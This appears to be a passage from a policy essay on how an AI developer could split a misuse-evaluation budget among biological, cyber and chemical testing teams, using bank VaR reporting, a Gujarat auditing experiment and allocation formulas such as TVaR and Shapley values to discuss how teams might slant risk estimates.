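Banks also report the risk of their trading, and regulators can compare the report with the outcome every day. Regulators call a day on which the trading loss exceeds the bank's reported VaR an exception. At the 99% level, about one trading day in a hundred should be an exception. The capital requirement is a multiple of VaR. The multiple is three if the bank has had up to four exceptions in the past year, and rises in steps to four at ten exceptions.

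In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) gathered these reports for 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013, giving 497 quarterly observations. Accurate models would produce an average of 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was only 0.09 in the calm years before 2007, when the models overstated risk, and 1.52 during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, when they understated it.

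Because the crisis surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had the most exceptions and when. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The comparison controls for lasting differences between banks and for events that hit all of them at once. Appetite for risk can't explain the result, because a bank that takes larger risks should report a larger VaR and still have exceptions on only one day in a hundred. With some further assumptions, the researchers estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its VaR by about 20%.

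The banks that were losing money may also have had bad models. To separate skill from incentive, the researchers used the fact that a fifth exception in a year brings extra scrutiny as well as a higher multiple. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can still hope to avoid a fifth, so it has a reason to report cautiously. A bank with four will probably have a fifth whatever it does, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks with up to three averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter, and those with four to eight averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven, whose models should have been more similar, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

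The jump is striking, but the group with four to eight exceptions has only 24 observations. Banks with many past exceptions may also have worse models, which the comparison doesn't fully account for. Still, the study found a plausible way for banks to lower their reported VaR. Reported VaR normally rises after markets become more volatile, but it rose less at banks with little equity, which suggests that they were choosing more convenient assumptions about volatility. The effect of low equity was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

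### A trading unit over its limit

These studies cover whole banks that report to a regulator, while a developer would divide a budget among its own teams. Plosser and Santos expect individual departments to face the same incentive, because banks allocate capital internally, but they can't test this with their data. A well-known failure at JPMorgan Chase shows how it might happen.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about 6.2 billion dollars in 2012 trading credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into difficulty. The office worked under limits on its VaR and other risk measures, which amount to a risk allowance. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the main public account of what went wrong. According to passages quoted by Common Dreams (2013), the bank's managers received regular reports that the portfolio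 had breached its limits, but they mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Traders, risk staff and analysts at the office often criticized the risk measures as inaccurate and proposed changes that would produce lower figures.

JPMorgan made one of these changes in late January 2012, while the office was over its limit. Analysts had concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and the bank "hurriedly adopted" a replacement. It withdrew the new model that May, after the scandal broke, according to a summary of the Senate report in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

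The analysts may have believed what they said. Risk models are often too cautious, as the low number of exceptions before 2007 shows, and a bank should replace one that is. But the timing is damaging, because the office had the strongest reason to find fault with its model just when the model's figures put it over its limit. The case is known because it ended in a huge loss, so it is weak evidence of how often units behave like this. It does show that a unit can get back within its limit without reducing its risk or falsifying any measurements. An evaluation team, or a product group whose release depended on the team's figures, could do the same by arguing for a different loss model.

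### Security grants and a list of 77,069 sites

The counter-terrorism grants of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) are the closest case to a spending budget, because a state or city that looks more exposed to attack can expect more money.

The department built the National Asset Database to decide what needed protecting. The Congressional Research Service (2007) traces it to a list of 160 sites, including nuclear plants and chemical works, that federal officials began in the spring of 2003. By January 2006 it had 77,069 entries, which the DHS Office of Inspector General examined in *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006). According to MarineLink's *DHS Release Report on Asset Database* (2006), many were not critical to the country's security, and the data collection needed significant changes. Headlines collected in beSpacific's *DHS IG Audit of National Asset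 Database* mention a petting zoo and a kangaroo centre, and report that Indiana had the most sites of any state.

This was embarrassing because New York had just suffered a large cut in its grant. *DHS "Critical Infrastructure"* (2006), an article on Military.com, linked some of the shortcomings in that year's allocation to the database. Together, these facts don't prove that states padded their lists to win money, though they may have.

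A petting zoo on a list doesn't prove that a state padded the list to get a larger grant. That would require evidence that officials expected a longer list to bring more money and that they included sites the instructions told them to leave out. The department's explanation suggests that neither was the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that DHS described the database as an inventory from which it would later select the important sites, and that it had a separate list of about 2,200 sites it considered critical. An official also said that the database informed grant decisions but didn't determine them. If the department wanted a complete inventory, a state that listed its petting zoos may have followed the instructions, and a state that listed only its power stations may have misunderstood them. But the department had an interest in playing down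 the problem, so its account doesn't rule out padding.

Unclear instructions would harm a developer nearly as much as dishonesty, because a team that listed more attack scenarios than the others could receive more money without exaggerating anything. For port protection grants, the department used Coast Guard data instead of the database. This replaced a disputed list with information from a specialist agency, although such an agency can have interests of its own.

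The grants therefore offer only weak support for the prediction that funding by measured risk leads people to exaggerate the risk. The prediction is still reasonable, since banks clearly responded to the opposite incentive. But a bank saving billions in capital may respond more strongly than a scientist whose team could gain two more colleagues, and the banking evidence doesn't measure that difference.

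### Auditors who stopped depending on their clients

All the evidence so far comes from observing people under rules that researchers did not control. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat deliberately changed the incentives. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the average audit price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, which many auditors were apparently not doing.

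Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

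Those figures describe plants that stayed under the old system. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
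- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

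Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not clearly rise. Extreme readings from a few plants also affected the average, and capping them lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. Before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once in a year.

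The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the checks or the central fund. The bonuses for accuracy may have had an effect of their own, because reported pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so this evidence only compares years and has no randomised control.

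For evaluation teams, the experiment supports separating an evaluator's income from its findings, which the tail rule would link. However, the auditors had been hiding danger to please a client, not exaggerating it to win funding. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. An engineer could return to the same chimney and repeat the smoke measurement, a condition that is especially hard to reproduce.

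### What events can reveal about a report

A second team can check some of an evaluation team's findings, such as whether a model can exploit a certain software flaw, by rerunning the test. But no second measurement can settle how often attacks will happen or how much damage they will do.

Losses beyond VaR, called exceptions, happen often enough that a regulator has a good chance of noticing within a year if a bank greatly understates its VaR. If a bank has exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%, and the days are independent, it has an 87% chance of at least five exceptions in 250 trading days. A bank with an accurate VaR has an 11% chance.

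Suppose a developer uses a risk charge, and the biological team reports the illustrative example's annual probability of 0.2% when the truth is 0.6%. This is the same threefold understatement, but the developer would have to wait about 340 years for an 87% chance of seeing at least one attack. A team that had correctly reported 0.2% would also have a 49% chance of seeing one in that time. Exaggeration would be just as hard to catch. If a team with a spending budget reported 0.6% when the truth was 0.2%, ten years without an attack would be little evidence against its figure, because that would happen 94% of the time even if the figure were right.

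Counting exceptions also doesn't test estimates of the size of losses, since a bank could have the right number of exceptions and still badly misjudge how much it would lose on its worst day.

Even when there are many events overall, errors in the estimated probability of rare ones are hard to detect. The German banks' worst errors were for borrowers with a reported default probability of about 0.06% and an actual rate of 0.53%. In an illustrative portfolio of 200 such loans, the reported figure implies 0.12 defaults a year and the actual rate about one. If defaults were independent, the bank would still have no defaults in roughly a third of years. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they combined nearly 240,000 observations from dozens of banks. Supervisors had to judge one model at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Regulators have since agreed on minimum default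 probabilities and on a limit to how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital.

Comparing several estimates of the same risk, as Plosser and Santos did, doesn't require any events to have occurred, so a developer could use this method to assess misuse risk. It would reveal a team whose estimates were consistently higher than everyone else's, but not an error that all the estimators shared. If each of them stood to gain from a high figure, their agreement would be weak evidence that the figure was right.

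## Choosing a rule and protecting it from manipulation

Several formulas would give more testing money to the larger risks, and most of them produce similar shares from the same loss estimates. Slanted estimates can change the shares far more than a different formula would, so a developer has to protect the estimates from manipulation whichever rule it picks.

### Six rules on the same example

The table shows what percentage of the budget goes to each team under six rules in the illustrative example, using the 99% level where a rule requires one. The last column gives the chemical team's share if it reports a loss of 60 billion dollars per attack instead of 10 billion.

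| Rule | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | Chemical, after exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Expected loss | 64.5 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| TVaR (tail contributions) | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Stand-alone TVaR | 76.9 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| Shapley value of TVaR | 81.1 | 16.9 | 1.9 | 13.0 |
| 30% equally, 70% by TVaR | 68.3 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 23.5 |

Equal shares give nobody a reason to slant an estimate, because the estimates don't affect the money. But chemical testing then gets as much as biological testing, even though the chemical domain has a twentieth of the biological domain's expected loss. The shares also depend on how the developer divides the domains, which varies between companies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, OpenAI and Meta treat biological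 and chemical threats as one category, while G42 lists biological threats but not chemical ones. If the developer in the example merged the two, cyber's share would rise from a third to a half.

Dividing the budget in proportion to expected loss avoids arguments about the confidence level, and teams that merge keep the same combined share. However, it gives extreme losses no extra weight, and it rewards a team for exaggerating how often attacks happen. The chemical team would get 25% of the budget by reporting ten times as many attacks. This may still be safer than a rule that rewards exaggerating worst-case damage, because outsiders can check frequencies more easily.

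The tail rule puts the most weight on the worst years and treats merged teams consistently, but it is unstable because an exaggerated chemical loss can reduce cyber's share to zero. Under stand-alone TVaR, the same exaggeration lowers cyber's share by only about three percentage points, and every domain with any risk gets some of the budget. But stand-alone TVaR ignores whether attacks happen in the same years, and it penalises teams that merge.

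A domain's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to TVaR across all the orders in which the domains could join. Suppose biology joins first, then chemical, then cyber. Biology alone has a TVaR of 200 billion dollars. Chemical attacks fill the other 0.8 percentage points of the tail with losses of 10 billion, which raises TVaR to 208 billion. Cyberattacks then replace those losses with losses of 50 billion, which raises TVaR to 240 billion. The table gives the amount each domain adds in all six orders, in billions of dollars.

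| Order of joining | Biological | Cyber | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, cyber, chemical | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Biological, chemical, cyber | 200 | 32 | 8 |
| Cyber, biological, chemical | 190 | 50 | 0 |
| Cyber, chemical, biological | 190 | 50 | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, cyber | 198 | 32 | 10 |
| Chemical, cyber, biological | 190 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 194.7 | 40.7 | 4.7 |

Chemical attacks get a small share because they add to TVaR in the orders where they join before cyberattacks. Unlike Euler allocation, the Shapley value is strongly monotonic. It can violate "no undercut", but that hardly matters for evaluation teams. The developer must also calculate TVaR for every combination of domains, which takes seven calculations for three domains and 1,023 for ten, but all of them can use the same simulated years.

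The mixed rule in the last row guarantees each domain a tenth of the budget. On a budget of 24 million dollars, biology gets 3.6 million less than under the pure tail rule. The mixed rule reduces the effect of an exaggerated loss but doesn't remove the reason to exaggerate.

Millossovich and colleagues proposed stress allocation in 2021. In one version, which Guan and colleagues describe, the rule gives extra weight to the years that are bad for one domain by its own standards, repeats this for each domain, and averages the weights. Each domain's amount is its average loss under those weights. The weights depend only on how each domain's years rank, so a chemical team that multiplied its losses by six would multiply its own amount by six and leave the others' amounts unchanged.

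The amounts no longer add up to a risk measure of the total, which matters to an insurer that must hold that much capital. Guan and colleagues note that firms sometimes set the total by other means, and a fixed testing budget is one such total. But once the developer converts the amounts into percentages of that budget, a team that exaggerates still takes money from the others. The method also requires a full ranking of years, and in this example at least 98% of each domain's years tie at zero. The table omits the method because the developer would have to break those ties artificially and choose how strongly to weight the bad years.

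The three rules that use only TVaR give biology between 76.9% and 83.3% of the budget, but a tenfold change in the estimated probability of a biological attack can move biology's tail share by 44 percentage points. It would make little sense to spend months choosing between Shapley and Euler while letting the team whose budget depends on that probability estimate it. None of the six rules accounts for what the developer could learn from another test.

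### Why accurate tail forecasts are hard to reward

A developer could try using a scoring rule to pay its forecasters for accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that penalises a forecast according to what happens, so that forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report what they believe. Squared error works this way for forecasts of an average, but Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule does so for TVaR alone.

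A small example shows why. Suppose one risk costs 100 billion dollars every year, so its 99% TVaR is 100 billion. Another has a 0.5% chance of costing 200 billion and otherwise costs nothing. Half of its worst 1% of years cost 200 billion and half cost nothing, so its TVaR is also 100 billion. A working scoring rule would make 100 billion the best report for each. Now suppose a coin toss decides which risk applies. Each report's expected penalty is the average of its penalties under the two risks, so 100 billion would still have to be the best report. But the true TVaR is now 125 billion, because 0.25 percentage points of the tail cost 200 billion and 0.75 cost 100 billion.

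Fissler and Ziegel found a way round this in 2016, which is to ask for VaR and TVaR together. If $v$ is the reported VaR, $t$ the reported TVaR and $x$ the actual loss, one penalty from their family is

$$\ln t+\frac{1}{t}\Bigl(v+\frac{\max(x-v,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\Bigr).$$

For any $t$, the average of the bracket is smallest when $v$ is the true VaR, where it equals the true TVaR, $T$. The average penalty is then $\ln t+T/t$, which is smallest at $t=T$.

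The score favors accurate forecasters on average, but catastrophes are so rare that this advantage would take centuries to appear. In the illustrative example, an accurate forecaster reports a VaR of 50 billion and a TVaR of 240 billion. A rival who puts the probability of a biological attack at 0.05% instead of 0.2% reports the same VaR but a TVaR of 97.5 billion. In a year without a biological attack, the accurate forecaster's penalty is 5.69 and the rival's is 5.09. In a year with one, the penalties are about 402 and 979. But 98% of decades have no biological attack, and in all of those the rival's penalty is lower. Somebody who reported no biological risk at all would have a lower penalty still. Scoring forecasters this way would discourage the exaggeration that a spending budget encourages, but it would discourage correct warnings just as much.

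Fissler and Hoga showed that ordinary scoring rules also fail for tail contributions, which they call marginal expected shortfall. They propose comparing forecasts first on the VaR of the total and then, only if the forecasts tie, on the contribution.

Other recent work tests whether a forecast is too low, without trying to reward the forecaster. Wang, Wang and Ziegel proposed in 2022 a method that resembles betting against the forecast. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it each year. Each unit staked pays back

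$$\frac{\max(x-v,\,0)}{(1-\alpha)(t-v)}.$$

If the VaR is right and the TVaR isn't too low, the average payout is at most 1, so the tester can't expect to profit. The chance that the tester's balance ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The tester can check every year and reject the forecast as soon as the balance reaches 20, without choosing a sample size beforehand.

This is convenient for a bank with daily losses, but for misuse it's still very slow. Suppose a team reports the example's figures but the true probability of a biological attack is 0.6% a year. The balance grows fastest in the long run if the stake is about 0.4% of it. With that stake, the balance triples after each attack and shrinks by 0.4% in each year without one. At its average growth rate, it would reach 20 after about 1,150 years.

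Developers can get more from scoring forecasts whose outcomes will be known soon. Before a laboratory trial, for instance, each team could state the probability that novices with the model will outperform those without it, and developers could score these forecasts with ordinary scoring rules. A good record on such forecasts is some reason to trust a team's judgement, but it provides little evidence about how often attackers will strike.

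### Protections and what they cost

Since rewards can't do much, the developer has to rely on how it organises the work. The most important step is to separate the people who assign probabilities and losses to scenarios from the people whose budgets depend on the results. The biological team would still describe possible attacks and report what the model can do, but another office would supply the numbers for the loss model. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for protecting assessors' income in this way. However, the separation requires a second group of scarce experts and gives more people access to dangerous details, and the estimators may miss what the testers noticed.

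Many companies may not have a suitable office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published commitments of twelve companies, and the median score on having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company could have such staff without mentioning them in its framework, but then outsiders couldn't count on their independence.

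The developer should also fix the confidence level and a cap on the loss it will count in each domain before any team knows its results. On a budget of 24 million dollars, the cyber team would gain 3.9 million if it persuaded the developer to lower the level from 99% to 97.5%. A cap of 20 billion on chemical losses would stop the chemical team from pushing cyber out of the tail. But caps can also reduce the reward for real discoveries. If the cyber team found the threat to the power grid described earlier, with a loss of 400 billion, a cap of 100 billion would cut its reward from about 2.5 million dollars to 0.4 million. Someone outside the team therefore needs authority to raise a cap when the evidence is good, and teams will have a reason to lobby that person.

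A guaranteed minimum for each domain funds some testing in domains that would get nothing under the tail rule. But it takes money from the domain with the largest risk, and it rewards teams for splitting in two unless the developer also fixes the list of domains. The minimum should cover at least one competent evaluation. If an adequate chemical study costs 2 million dollars, a guarantee of 1 million may buy very little.

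The developer should fund work that helps several domains before dividing the rest of the budget, so that no team has to pay for that work out of its own share. But every team will then have a reason to describe its favourite project as shared, and somebody will have to reject most of these claims.

Re-testing a random sample of results makes false reports riskier. The Frontier Model Forum lists replication as one way for third parties to confirm a developer's assessments. How well it deters depends on how many results a team would have to distort. Suppose an independent group has a 20% chance of repeating any given result and catches 80% of the false results it repeats, so each false result has a 16% chance of discovery. If a team stood to gain 4.6 million dollars from one false result and would lose that gain if caught, deterring it would take a further penalty of about 24 million dollars,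 which is the whole budget. If the same gain required ten false results, the chance of catching at least one would be 83%, and a further penalty of 1 million dollars would be enough.

Repeating a fifth of the tests raises testing costs by roughly a fifth, and by far more if the sample includes an eight-week laboratory trial. Harsh penalties would also hurt honest teams, because two groups using different tools can get very different results from the same model. Repeating tests can't verify loss estimates, which is another reason to assign those estimates to someone outside the team.

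Finally, the developer shouldn't cut a team's budget for at least a year or two after the team reports a reassuring result. The team then has less reason to avoid experiments that might lower its risk estimate, but money stays in a domain that may no longer need it. The developer also has to keep a reserve to fund increases for other teams, because it can't take that money from the protected team.

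Suppose a developer combines these protections on a budget of 24 million dollars. It sets aside 4 million for shared work and 2 million for re-tests and the reserve. It divides 30% of the remaining 18 million equally and the rest by tail contribution. Biology gets 12.3 million, cyber 3.9 million and chemical 1.8 million. The tail rule now allocates 12.6 million, just over half the budget. The chemical team's gain from exaggerating its losses falls from 4.6 million to 2.4 million.

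### Current requirements on evaluation resources

European rules and the main proposals from AI companies mostly concern whether each evaluation has enough resources. Neither appears to prescribe how a developer should divide resources among domains.

The most detailed text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which is closer to a standard of sufficiency than to proportional funding. Evaluation teams must have adequate computing time, staff and engineering support, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as enough time for most risks and methods.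 They must also try at least as hard as the relevant attackers could to draw out a model's abilities.

These standards work like a minimum for each domain. The chapter names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together as one risk that developers must consider, so a chemical budget of zero would be hard to defend unless the biological team also did the chemical testing.

The chapter's independence provisions also bear on the tail rule. Developers must use qualified independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or an early search finds nobody suitable. "Independent" excludes financial dependence on the developer, so an evaluator that relied on a tail-based share of the developer's budget would probably not qualify. For internal staff, the chapter lists incentives that encourage unbiased assessment as one sign of a healthy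 risk culture. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. But that executive could still both approve the biological team's loss estimates and set its budget, and the tail rule needs different people to do those two jobs.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the European code, comes closest to a rule for dividing a safety budget. It allocates evaluation time in proportion to the size and nature of the risk and to the complexity and novelty of the test. It gives no formula for combining these factors, which can conflict, as when a well-understood test covers the largest risk. Still, including the difficulty of the test improves on a rule based only on losses.

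OpenAI's approach starts with the safety case, the argument a company must make before it proceeds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk and calls them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release. The September guidelines concern training and misalignment more than misuse, but applying the same method to misuse would produce a different budget from the tail rule's. A strong argument about biology can't make up for a missing one about chemical weapons, so the next dollar should go wherever the case is weakest.

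In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. The government could block a release or a training run, and evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access". These testers could supply the independent loss estimates that the tail rule requires. The proposal would also make those estimates more consequential, because a high one could stop a product as well as fund a team.

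SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 7 December 2026, goes further in regulating spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says it would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. A legal minimum would make it harder for a developer to pay for a larger biological budget by cutting safety work elsewhere in the company, but a minimum on total spending wouldn't by itself determine how much each domain receives.
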